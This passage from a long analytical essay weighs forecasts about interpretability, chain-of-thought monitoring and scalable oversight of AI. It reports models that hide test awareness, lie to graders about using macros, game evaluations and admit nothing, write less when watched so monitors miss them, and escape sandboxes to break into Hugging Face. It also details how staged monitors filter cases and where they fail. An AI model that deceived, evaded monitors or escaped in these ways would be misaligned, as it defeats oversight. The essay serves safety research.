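The post also quotes Hubinger's argument that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception. A factory cleaning robot has no plan for a jungle. Similarly, a model might behave well around overseers as a general policy and consider betraying them only when it got the chance. Even a perfectly accurate tool for reading the model's current thoughts would find no sign of deception before then. This objection is stronger than any complaint about the tools of 2023 because it would still apply to better tools of the same kind.

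The post's one testable prediction was that if DeepMind announced it had discovered deception in a language model, the discovery would far more likely have come from ordinary prompting than from interpretability alone.

### What Amodei promised

Amodei's essay says Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Separately, Amodei would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years (2030 to 2035), interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI. He called this an "MRI for AI" and imagined using it as doctors do, by scanning a model, treating it, then scanning it again. He worried that AI might advance too fast for interpretability to be ready in time.

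The optimism came from recent results. Anthropic's researchers had traced how a model, asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, gets to "Austin" by way of "Texas". They had also found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, so they may have found only about 3% or less. In another experiment, one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams identified it, some using interpretability tools.

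Amodei and Nanda disagreed less than their conclusions suggest, because they applied different standards. A tool that reliably found 60% of the problems in today's models would meet Anthropic's 2027 goal of detecting "most" problems, but it would fall far short of giving a 99.9% chance of stopping a superintelligence. Anthropic's goal is also hard to assess, because nobody can tell what share of problems a tool detects without knowing how many remain undiscovered.

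In August 2025, four months after the essay, Potts still could not point to a success story in safety. If a livelihood had depended on assessing a model's risk, Potts would have relied for now on large teams of people and AIs trying to expose the model's weaknesses through its behaviour. But Potts would also have invested in interpretability, expecting behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rose. By that December, Nanda had a partial answer to the lack of a success story. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda named Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influential example of what the field could do.

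### Turning activations into text

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, which described a way to translate a model's activations into sentences. Nobody knows the correct translations, so the researchers could not train the translator on them. Instead, they trained it so that the original activations could be reconstructed from its output, as in a sparse autoencoder, but with written text in place of a set of features.

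A natural language autoencoder consists of two networks, both adapted from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives the activations from one layer at one point in a text, which form a long list of numbers h, and writes a description of up to a few hundred words. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to work out the original numbers. If its answer is ĥ, training tries to minimise the average of

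‖h − ĥ‖²

At first the verbaliser produces nonsense, because it has never received such a list as input. The researchers therefore first train both networks on summaries of the original text written by another Claude model. The verbaliser is then trained by trial and error, which reinforces the descriptions that lead to the most accurate reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns to make better use of those descriptions.

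The researchers score the result on a scale where 0 means no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect. With the summaries alone, the networks typically scored 0.3 or 0.4, and further training raised their scores to between 0.6 and 0.8.

To test whether the descriptions were related to the model's behaviour, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The description at the end of that line suggested that the model was already planning to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's own activations. The model then ended its line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

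### What the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found

Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user's first language as "really" Russian well before it wrote anything. The researchers therefore looked for faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. This is the kind of success that Potts had found lacking, although the fault did not involve deception.

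The audit also examined whether the model detected that it was being tested. In one simulation, the model is shown that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer, and in one such run its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the verbaliser's description of its activations included the phrase "constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

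Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the check on 16 evaluations. They took 50 random points from each response and counted the response as aware if the description of any point referred to a test. On 10 of the evaluations, more than 5% of responses counted as aware, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives figures of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% for a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% for real conversations with users.

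A figure of 26% means that 26% of responses counted as aware, not that the model was 26% sure it was being tested. A response counted if any of its 50 descriptions mentioned a test, so even if each description had just a 1% chance of doing so, about 40% of responses would count. Changes in measured awareness are more informative than its level. It fell or stayed the same when the researchers rewrote evaluations to be more realistic. It rose when they strengthened the model's internal representation of being in a test and fell when they weakened it, as they had predicted.

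The method also missed things on the blackmail evaluation, where it found less awareness of being tested than the model had openly expressed in writing. The researchers think this is mostly because they sampled only 50 points in a response thousands of words long, but even descriptions taken right next to an explicit mention of the test did not reflect it.

A model that recognizes a test without saying so is not necessarily being deceptive. OpenAI found that models which often reason about how they are being evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Ignoring this awareness could therefore lead testers to underestimate how well a model behaves in real use, as well as to overestimate it.

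A case from the audit of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, comes closer to deception. The model was told not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut, but it used one and added a line to its script stating that it had not. The descriptions presented this line as a trick to mislead whoever was grading the work. A careful reader of the script could have caught the false statement but could only have guessed at the motive, and interpretability supplied evidence about that motive.

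The 2023 prediction is reasonably consistent with these cases. In another case, Opus 4.6 received a wrong answer, 492, from a rigged calculator and reported its own answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. Automated tests of the model's behaviour found the problem, and the descriptions later helped explain it.

### A hidden motive and the limits of a good score

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran a harder test, using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores AI answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. The flaws came from an invented academic paper and included giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. An AI auditor had to identify the common goal behind the model's odd behaviors. With the new method, but without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Without the method,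 it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

This is a large improvement, and it refutes the 2023 critique if "out of reach" meant that interpretability could never help to uncover a concealed motive. But the failure rate is still at least 85%, and the auditor had help. The researchers trained the verbaliser on a layer where earlier work had located the motive. Verbalisers trained on a later layer never mentioned it, although they did detect specific habits. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

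Even a high reconstruction score would not show that a description is true. Suppose a model reads a history of Korea's Joseon dynasty and the verbaliser names a king whom the text never mentions. The wrong name still indicates that the subject is Korean court history, so the reconstructor can rebuild the activations quite well from a false statement. The researchers found this pattern when they deleted statements from descriptions. Deleting true statements harmed reconstruction most, but deleting false statements on a related subject harmed it more than deleting irrelevant ones. Reconstruction also improved while the rate of false statements in the descriptions stayed about the same.

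A description can also score well while leaving out a model's intention to deceive. If that intention accounted for 1% of the variation in the model's activations, omitting it would lower the score by only about 0.01 points. The verbaliser is itself a language model, so it might infer something plausible that the activations do not contain.

The two networks could in theory have developed a private code in which words did not have their usual meanings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructor did almost as well as before, so such a code is unlikely to explain the results.

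People can check a description's claims about the input by reading the input, but they can't check its claims about what the model was thinking this way, and those are the claims that matter for deception. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods. The tool is useful for suggesting what to investigate, but a description that mentions no deception is weak evidence that there was none.

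### Where the forecasts stand

On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, which had proved difficult. Over the previous year, the team had turned towards work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Translating activations into text was going better, and Anthropic was already building monitors on tools that do this and running them in production. But the team did not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

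One reason for the change was that models were doing more of their thinking without writing it down, so Anthropic expected black-box monitoring to get worse. Another was a series of incidents, including cyberattacks by models on real systems, after which the company needed to find out why a model had acted as it did. These developments increase the need for interpretability without making it more reliable.

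Anthropic now uses interpretability much as Nanda recommended, as one layer among several. Lindsey leaves open the possibility that the tools will become reliable enough, whereas Nanda expects that they won't without a breakthrough.

| Entry | Nanda | Anthropic's goal, as stated by Amodei | Amodei's longer bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | May 2025 | April 2025 | April 2025 |
| Goal | Highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence (denied) | Detecting most model problems | Diagnosing problems in very advanced AI |
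| Reliability | Perhaps 99.9% | "Reliably" | "Reliable" |
| Deadline | None, but assumes no major breakthrough | 2027 | 2030 to 2035 |
| Reason | Imperfect tools, no ground truth, possible concealment | Progress on features and circuits | The same progress |
| Outcome by December 2026 | Held so far | Not yet due, and too vague to score exactly | Not yet due |

Nanda's claim has not been tested directly, because nobody has built a superintelligence. But if the best available tools miss a planted motive in a small, older model most of the time, they are unlikely to do better against a system that is trying to defeat them. Anthropic has until 2027 to meet its goal. To show that it had, the company would need to specify a list of problems in advance, have outsiders hide some of them in models, and report how many its tools found and how many they missed.

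## The claim that monitoring written reasoning will stop working

Reasoning models write down many of their plans, so developers can get some idea of them without translating activations. In May 2026 Taylor and colleagues at UK AISI called this text the most informative signal that monitors currently have. Investigators depend on it too. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, led an outside inquiry into the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana* (2026), Greenblatt wrote that a lack of written reasoning would have greatly hampered the inquiry.

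Claims that developers should not count on a model's written reasoning vary in strength. The strongest is that reading it never worked, because a chain of thought is an account with little connection to how the model reached its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a joint paper from July 2025, claims that reading it works but is fragile. Taylor and colleagues forecast in May 2026 that the method is likely to become less effective unless someone intervenes. Evidence that refutes the first claim may not affect the other two.

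### Why a model writes down its plans

Nearly all leading models are transformers, a type of neural network that writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce a token, the model passes activations up through its layers once. A result from a high layer can reach a lower one only if the model writes it down, which makes it part of the input for the next token. If a model has 100 layers and each performs one step of reasoning, the model can complete at most 100 steps that build on one another without writing anything. If it writes 1,000 tokens first, it can complete about 100,000.

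On a hard enough task, a model needs its chain of thought as working memory, much as most people need paper to multiply six-digit numbers. Models also tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* treats the need as a firmer basis for monitoring than the tendency, which a model might lose.

A model's written reasoning is usually readable because models learn to write from human language. It is often candid because developers mostly reward the final answer rather than the reasoning, so training puts little pressure on models to leave out incriminating material. Models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their scoring, and have explained that they were transferring money because of instructions on a website.

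None of this guarantees that a model will write down the incriminating part of its reasoning, and some dangerous actions need hardly any reasoning. The joint paper also describes several ways monitoring could become less reliable. If developers train models much longer on results alone, the written reasoning could drift away from ordinary English. If they reward the reasoning for being short or inoffensive, it may come to reflect what the graders like. Rewarding only the answers could have a similar but weaker effect, because the same weights produce both the answers and the reasoning. New model designs could also let models do more of their reasoning in their activations instead of in text.

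The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from an industry body, warns of commercial pressure as well as technical change. Training accidents are another risk. OpenAI discovered that it had unintentionally graded some models' reasoning during training, and concluded that this probably had no substantial effect on their monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the accident would otherwise have raised.

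### Does the text give the real reasons?

The best-known evidence that models' written reasoning often omits what influenced their answers comes from an experiment Anthropic ran in April 2025. The researchers gave two models test questions along with hints about the answers. Whenever a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026). The researchers then rewarded models for choosing wrong answers the hints pointed to. The models often wrote false justifications for these answers and didn't mention the hint.

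This result shows that a chain of thought is not always a complete record. But a model can copy a hinted answer without any reasoning, so the test measures whether it tends to mention an influence it didn't need to write about, which is a narrower question than whether monitoring works. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* makes this criticism of faithfulness tests in general, and adds that most of them use simple questions and answers.

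A hint can also shape the text without appearing in it. If a hint points to answer B, the model might consider B first and find an argument for it. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava examined this possibility in a July 2026 ACL conference paper that Exame also describes. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. This makes 25% a poor estimate of how much of a model's reasoning a reader can trust. The explanations weren't necessarily honest, though, because the other tests could be too lenient.

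A monitor doesn't need a complete record of a model's reasoning, only enough to catch misbehaviour it would otherwise miss. OpenAI's December 2025 evaluations showed that reading the reasoning gave monitors this benefit in almost every setting. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper on those evaluations, found that longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor. A developer could therefore replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer, which would be similarly capable and easier to monitor but would use more computing power. Asking the model follow-up questions and showing the monitor the resulting reasoning also helped.

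These results refute the claim that reading written reasoning never worked. They still leave room for large gaps, because a monitor that relies on written reasoning can miss an action the model wrote nothing about. UK AISI ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that all five cheated and that some wrote almost no reasoning for the step where they did so. When researchers asked about it afterwards, the models identified what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. UK AISI did not think the models were trying to deceive anyone.

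### A reassuring result and its reversal

In March 2026 OpenAI tested whether 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1, could control their reasoning text. Its paper *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* describes more than 13,000 tasks, each of which combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The worst model followed the instructions 0.1% of the time and the best 15.4%. Models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it.

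Following a harmless instruction about style is only a stand-in for hiding a plan. A model that can't avoid capital letters in its reasoning will probably also struggle to keep a complicated scheme out of it, but a model could be bad at the first and good at the second. OpenAI called the test an early warning and said it did not know why the scores were so low. Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, but other trends looked encouraging. Control fell when models reasoned for longer, and in one open model it fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful results.

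The warning came within six months. On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which had far more control over its reasoning than its predecessors, along with the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary that quotes the card at length, reports that GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instructions in 1.7% of chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%.

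Astra also wrote less when it knew that a monitor was reading its reasoning, especially when it was doing something it shouldn't. This let it get past some monitors that read only its reasoning. Monitors that also read its actions still worked reliably in practice, according to Tomek Korbak of OpenAI. In another test, the researchers asked Astra to solve an extra maths problem without the monitor noticing, and a monitor looking for such problems caught it every time. OpenAI concluded that Astra probably can't hide reasoning that it needs to write down.

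*Astra is hard to monitor* objects that written reasoning can help with a harmful task without looking harmful, just as a plotter can use a notebook that the secret police read if it contains only things like train times. The maths test doesn't rule this out, because any working on the extra problem would have looked out of place, and the monitor knew what to look for.

Astra seemed better behaved than its predecessor in some ways. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, it set off about half as many of the more serious alerts as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. But the number of alerts depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor notices. If the monitor had gone from catching 90% of misbehaviour to catching 45%, alerts would have halved with no improvement in behaviour. Monitors that also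 read actions show no sign of a fall that large, but as models become harder to monitor, a low alert count becomes weaker evidence that they are safe.

People disagree about why monitorability fell. Korbak attributed the drop to a jump in intelligence, and ruled out direct training pressure on the model's reasoning and changes to its design as causes. *Astra is hard to monitor* finds the drop too large for greater intelligence alone to explain. Astra makes some use of recurrent depth, which passes activations through the same layers more than once, so the model can do more steps of computation before it has to write. OpenAI says recurrent depth made little difference.

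OpenAI's researchers returned to the question in November with *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026). They found that models that predict text better, or that have certain design changes, can do more reasoning without writing. They also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control over the reasoning. The reinforcement learning finding conflicts with the most hopeful trend in the March study, which came from a single open model. Pachocki and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

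The cause determines what developers can do. They can change the training data or avoid a particular design if that is the problem, but if ability itself is responsible, they can't restore monitorability without giving up some of what makes the model useful. The November results suggest that both kinds of cause contribute. Later that month OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was even better at evading reasoning monitors in some tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reports that monitors that could also see the model's actions still caught particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

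The claim that written reasoning is a fragile basis for monitoring has therefore held so far. It was a cautious claim. The joint paper said only that monitorability "may be fragile" and set no date, so several more years of successful monitoring would not have refuted it.

### The May forecast after seven months

UK AISI made a riskier forecast. When it was published, its lead author, Taylor, thought that people could usually catch AIs that deliberately did bad things. UK AISI then tracked the properties that made this possible while testing new models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), published on 2 December, reports the results. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the main figures.

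One property that matters for monitoring is how much a model can work out without writing. UK AISI gave models maths problems to solve without written working, and rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need. Earlier models could solve problems that would take a student up to about 6 minutes, while GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40. In September, after a short period of testing, UK AISI cautioned that its estimate for Astra might be too high because some of the problems could have been in the model's training data. Unless that explains most of the increase, the range of tasks for which a model needs to write out its reasoning has shrunk considerably in one generation.

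UK AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were told to do this, the result doesn't show how often they would do it unprompted.

If written reasoning becomes less useful, developers can fall back on monitors that read only a model's actions. The May report described this as a minimum level of oversight that would not be enough by itself. Evidence from December suggested that this minimum was lower than it had seemed. UK AISI placed models in simulated sandboxes under monitors of this kind. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, running without its safeguards, escaped undetected in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of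 its runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

Models also seem increasingly likely to raise the possibility that they are being tested. In 96% of the runs of one test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. Exame reports a November study of six OpenAI models in which suspicion of being tested appeared in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of sessions sampled from real coding work. A monitor's success rate in tests may therefore poorly predict its success in ordinary use, where models behave differently.

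The forecast got the direction right, and some properties weakened faster than UK AISI had anticipated. UK AISI also collected the evidence for this, but that is less of a concern because developers reported the same trend. Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than earlier versions, and OpenAI said the same of Astra.

The forecast also covered severity, on which the December results are less conclusive. The worst grade in the May report was for a problem that would substantially compromise a source of evidence and leave no clear fallback. Written reasoning has not reached that point. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, although it sees no sign that the trends will reverse by themselves.

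The forecast applies only "without intervention," so it will not have been wrong if developers act and monitorability recovers. Some developers have started to act. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic now assesses how major algorithmic advances affect monitorability before using them in training. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* recommends that outside evaluators verify how many steps of reasoning each company's models can perform without writing them down, including models used only internally. That would make it harder for a company to trade monitorability for ability without anyone noticing.

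### When reading more made a monitor worse

In one test by UK AISI, a monitor missed more violations when it could read the chain of thought. GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of a security simulation in which GPT-6 Astra had committed violations. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought, according to Exame.

OpenAI's account of the test doesn't give the number of records, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Rounded figures of 19% and 51% can't both come from the same set of fewer than 37 records, and even with 37 independent records, chance would rarely produce a gap this wide. It is harder to tell how far the result applies elsewhere, because it comes from one simulation and one pair of models, and OpenAI did not explain why the monitor did worse.

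The monitor may have found the agent's justifications convincing. Two models from the same family may also share blind spots, which would make one bad at evaluating the other's justifications. UK AISI couldn't freely test whether shared blind spots were the cause, because OpenAI had temporarily asked it to use only OpenAI models to process full reasoning. The institute said this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

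*Monitoring Monitorability* found that weak monitors improved when they could read a stronger agent's reasoning. Both results could be right if admissions in the reasoning help a monitor and plausible excuses mislead it. A developer could reduce the harm from excuses by having one monitor judge the actions before another reads the reasoning, and investigating if either raises an alarm. This would produce more false alarms, but an excuse could no longer cancel an alarm based on the actions.

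### The Hugging Face replay

OpenAI's strongest reply to the pessimists is a monitoring system it described on 29 October. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes its stages. Activation probes first screen a model's internal activity, and OpenAI sets them to accept many false alarms so that they miss less. Because the probes might overlook unfamiliar problems, OpenAI also passes on a random 5% of the activity they clear. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If something looks wrong, an AI investigator goes through the available transcripts and can run code to check the evidence. For sensitive work, a final stage compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

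Frontier training runs and OpenAI's internal coding work go straight to the reviewer, without the probes. The later stages mainly filter out false alarms and can't recover a case that an earlier stage has dismissed. If three successive stages each forward 95% of genuine cases, only about 86% reach a person.

To test the system, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the July incident. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the agents had broken into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This supports the view that the July failure resulted from gaps in monitoring coverage.

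A replay is weaker evidence than live detection. OpenAI expanded the system after the incident, knowing what had gone wrong, so it may have prepared the monitors for this case, even unintentionally. The agents in the recording could not react to being watched, whereas Astra writes less when it knows about a monitor. A replay of one incident also doesn't show how many false alarms the same settings would produce on an ordinary day, or whether a tired engineer would act on a real alarm. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* points out that nobody has published an independent validation.

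A case from September avoids most of these problems. During training, a model used a misconfigured network service to reach the internet from an environment that should have been closed. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours after the alert, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The monitors caught a real incident as it happened, but one catch can't establish a success rate, because nobody knows how many similar cases they missed.

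Neither case shows how much the written reasoning contributed. The system also monitors activations, tool use and network records, and an escape from a sandbox leaves traces in all of them. Monitoring could therefore still catch misbehaviour that leaves such traces, even if written reasoning became less useful. A model that deliberately underperforms on a safety test may leave none, and OpenAI acknowledged that it probably could not reliably catch Astra doing this covertly.

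Catching misbehaviour also achieves little if nobody acts on it. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an internal team at OpenAI noticed in late May that models under test had found a way onto the open internet. The break-in at Hugging Face followed in July.

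## The claim that people cannot supervise systems more capable than themselves

A monitor can flag an escape from a sandbox because people know what an escape looks like. As AI systems take on harder work, people may have a flawed design or a dangerous plan in front of them and not realise that anything is wrong with it. Some experts therefore expect supervision to fail even if people can see everything a system does. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

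1. To supervise a system, people have to judge whether its work is good.
2. Judging a piece of work takes about as much ability as producing it.
3. AI systems will become far more capable than people.
4. People will therefore be unable to supervise them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a similar argument in a widely read 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He wrote that a system smarter than people will consider options they never think of, and that people cannot work out in advance everything its actions will do in the world. He argued that they could do so only if the system were much weaker than they are in that field. In his example, people in the thirteenth century could study a correct design for an air conditioner and still not see why cold air comes out, because it relies on physics they don't know.

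### Who says "impossible"

Yudkowsky claimed that researchers were not on course to solve the problem of supervising more capable systems in time and on the first attempt at which failure would be fatal. He did not say that supervision is impossible in principle, and allowed that researchers could solve the problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), also attaches conditions to his warnings. RLHF trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, and in October 2026 he told reporters that it "will probably break down at some point". He also predicted that people would soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and would have to rely on AI to review AI, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*. In the Hinton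 Lectures that November, he called the existing fixes "promising but partial", according to Christiano and Wiblin's transcript. On a podcast quoted in thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he said that people would quite likely lose control at some point if AI development accelerated rapidly to superintelligence. He wants developers to slow down, which would make little sense if extra time could not help.

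Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports that Wang also strongly believed a good future was possible if the industry changed course.

The bluntest statement came two days later, in an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources. According to IBTimes UK's summary, an unnamed researcher said that if developers make models smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully". But Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that some people inside the companies thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

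### Is judging as hard as producing?

Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. To find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, a person may have to try 23 primes, but checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes a single multiplication.

At other times judging is harder. If a programmer claims that 50,000 lines of code contain no security flaw, a reviewer may have to understand the code better than the programmer did to confirm it. Proving that a flaw exists is simpler, because one input that breaks the program is enough.

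The air conditioner is an intermediate case. People in the thirteenth century could not have judged the design on paper, but they could have switched the machine on and felt the cold air. This kind of test works when a failure does little damage. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore most convincing for plans that nobody can test safely, and much less convincing for ordinary work.

People already supervise others who know more than they do. Patients choose surgeons and company boards oversee engineers, using track records, second opinions and the threat of dismissal. Economists call the difficulty of controlling someone who acts on your behalf the principal-agent problem. UK AISI researcher Voudouris argues in the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026) that AI creates a particularly hard version of this problem, because people can check only a fraction of what AI agents produce,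 and the agents lack human norms and incentives. For example, an AI agent may have no equivalent of a surgeon's fear of losing their licence.

Even researchers trying to solve the problem accept much of the argument. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, alignment researcher Jan Leike points out that people's ability to reliably evaluate difficult tasks doesn't improve as AI does. Leike proposes having AI help them evaluate. This is the idea behind scalable oversight, a set of methods meant to let weaker supervisors judge the work of more capable systems.

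### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed one such method, debate, in 2018. Two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a weaker judge, who decides which is right. They hoped that a judge who could not find a flaw alone could still recognise it when the opposing system pointed it out.

Suppose an AI writes a program to find the largest number in a list. The program starts with 0 and replaces it whenever it reaches a larger number. This works on every list the judge tries. A second AI then suggests the list [−3, −1]. The judge follows the program through that list, sees that it returns 0 when it should return −1, and rejects the program.

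In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested a similar arrangement on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In one pairing, the judge could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself, while the proposer could solve 62.5%. The critic raised the judge's score by 14 percentage points, with correct and incorrect solutions weighted equally. The judge made good use of criticism despite being far worse at solving the puzzles, which is evidence against the premise that judging takes comparable ability.

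Debate helped in three of the five pairings, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, so it could add little. The judges in those pairings also did much less checking once they had a critic's opinion to summarise. Where debate helped, a single critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of debate made no measurable difference.

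Human judges have also become more accurate after reading debates, though not accurate enough to rely on. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments. People chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve. Accuracy started low partly because the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so judges who had read a debate did only a little better than chance. Weighted voting among several judges reached 65.3% accuracy.

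AI judges started much higher but improved less consistently. GPT-5.2 rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also describe earlier work in which training models to debate in front of a weaker AI judge made them better at mathematics but taught them to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

Weak judges may do better with a cooperative format than with debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI systems worked through their disagreement step by step until they reached a consensus. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judges' results by 6.3% on average and slightly worsened those of two stronger groups. It also offers less protection, because neither system has an incentive to expose a mistake that benefits both. Debate has a similar weakness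 if the debaters collude against the judge.

### Training a strong model on weak labels

In weak-to-strong training, a weak supervisor trains a stronger model in the hope that the stronger model will outperform the supervisor. Suppose the supervisor labels film reviews as positive or negative and makes some mistakes, such as labelling "I have rarely slept so well in a cinema" as positive. The strong model can already interpret English well, and the simplest rule that fits most of the labels is whether the reviewer liked the film. If the model learns that rule, it will label this review as negative and correct the supervisor's mistake.

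Researchers measure success as the share of the possible improvement that the strong model achieves:

share recovered = (result with weak labels − supervisor's result) / (result with correct labels − supervisor's result)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 90% when trained on correct labels, the gap between them is 30 percentage points. A strong model that reaches 75% when trained on the supervisor's labels has recovered half of that gap.

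In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used a model at the level of GPT-2 to supervise GPT-4. With the best version of their method, GPT-4 performed about as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks, which was far better than its supervisor but worse than GPT-4 could do with correct labels. Elasky and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that the approach is viable in principle.

How well the method works depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. If the supervisor marks every sarcastic review as positive, the rule "say what the supervisor would say" fits the labels better than "say what the reviewer thought", and a capable model may learn the first rule. Yudkowsky raised this objection in 2022, writing that people's errors are regular and predictable, so a model that learns perfectly from their ratings will also learn their errors. The researchers in the OpenAI experiment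 could measure this effect because they had the correct answers, which they might not have for a system that knows more than any person.

### Oversight at a 400-point gap

The debate experiments were mainly meant to compare methods of supervision, not to measure how quickly supervision gets worse as the gap in ability grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues tried to measure that decline in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) by having models of different ability play four games in which one side tried to evade oversight and the other tried to stop it.

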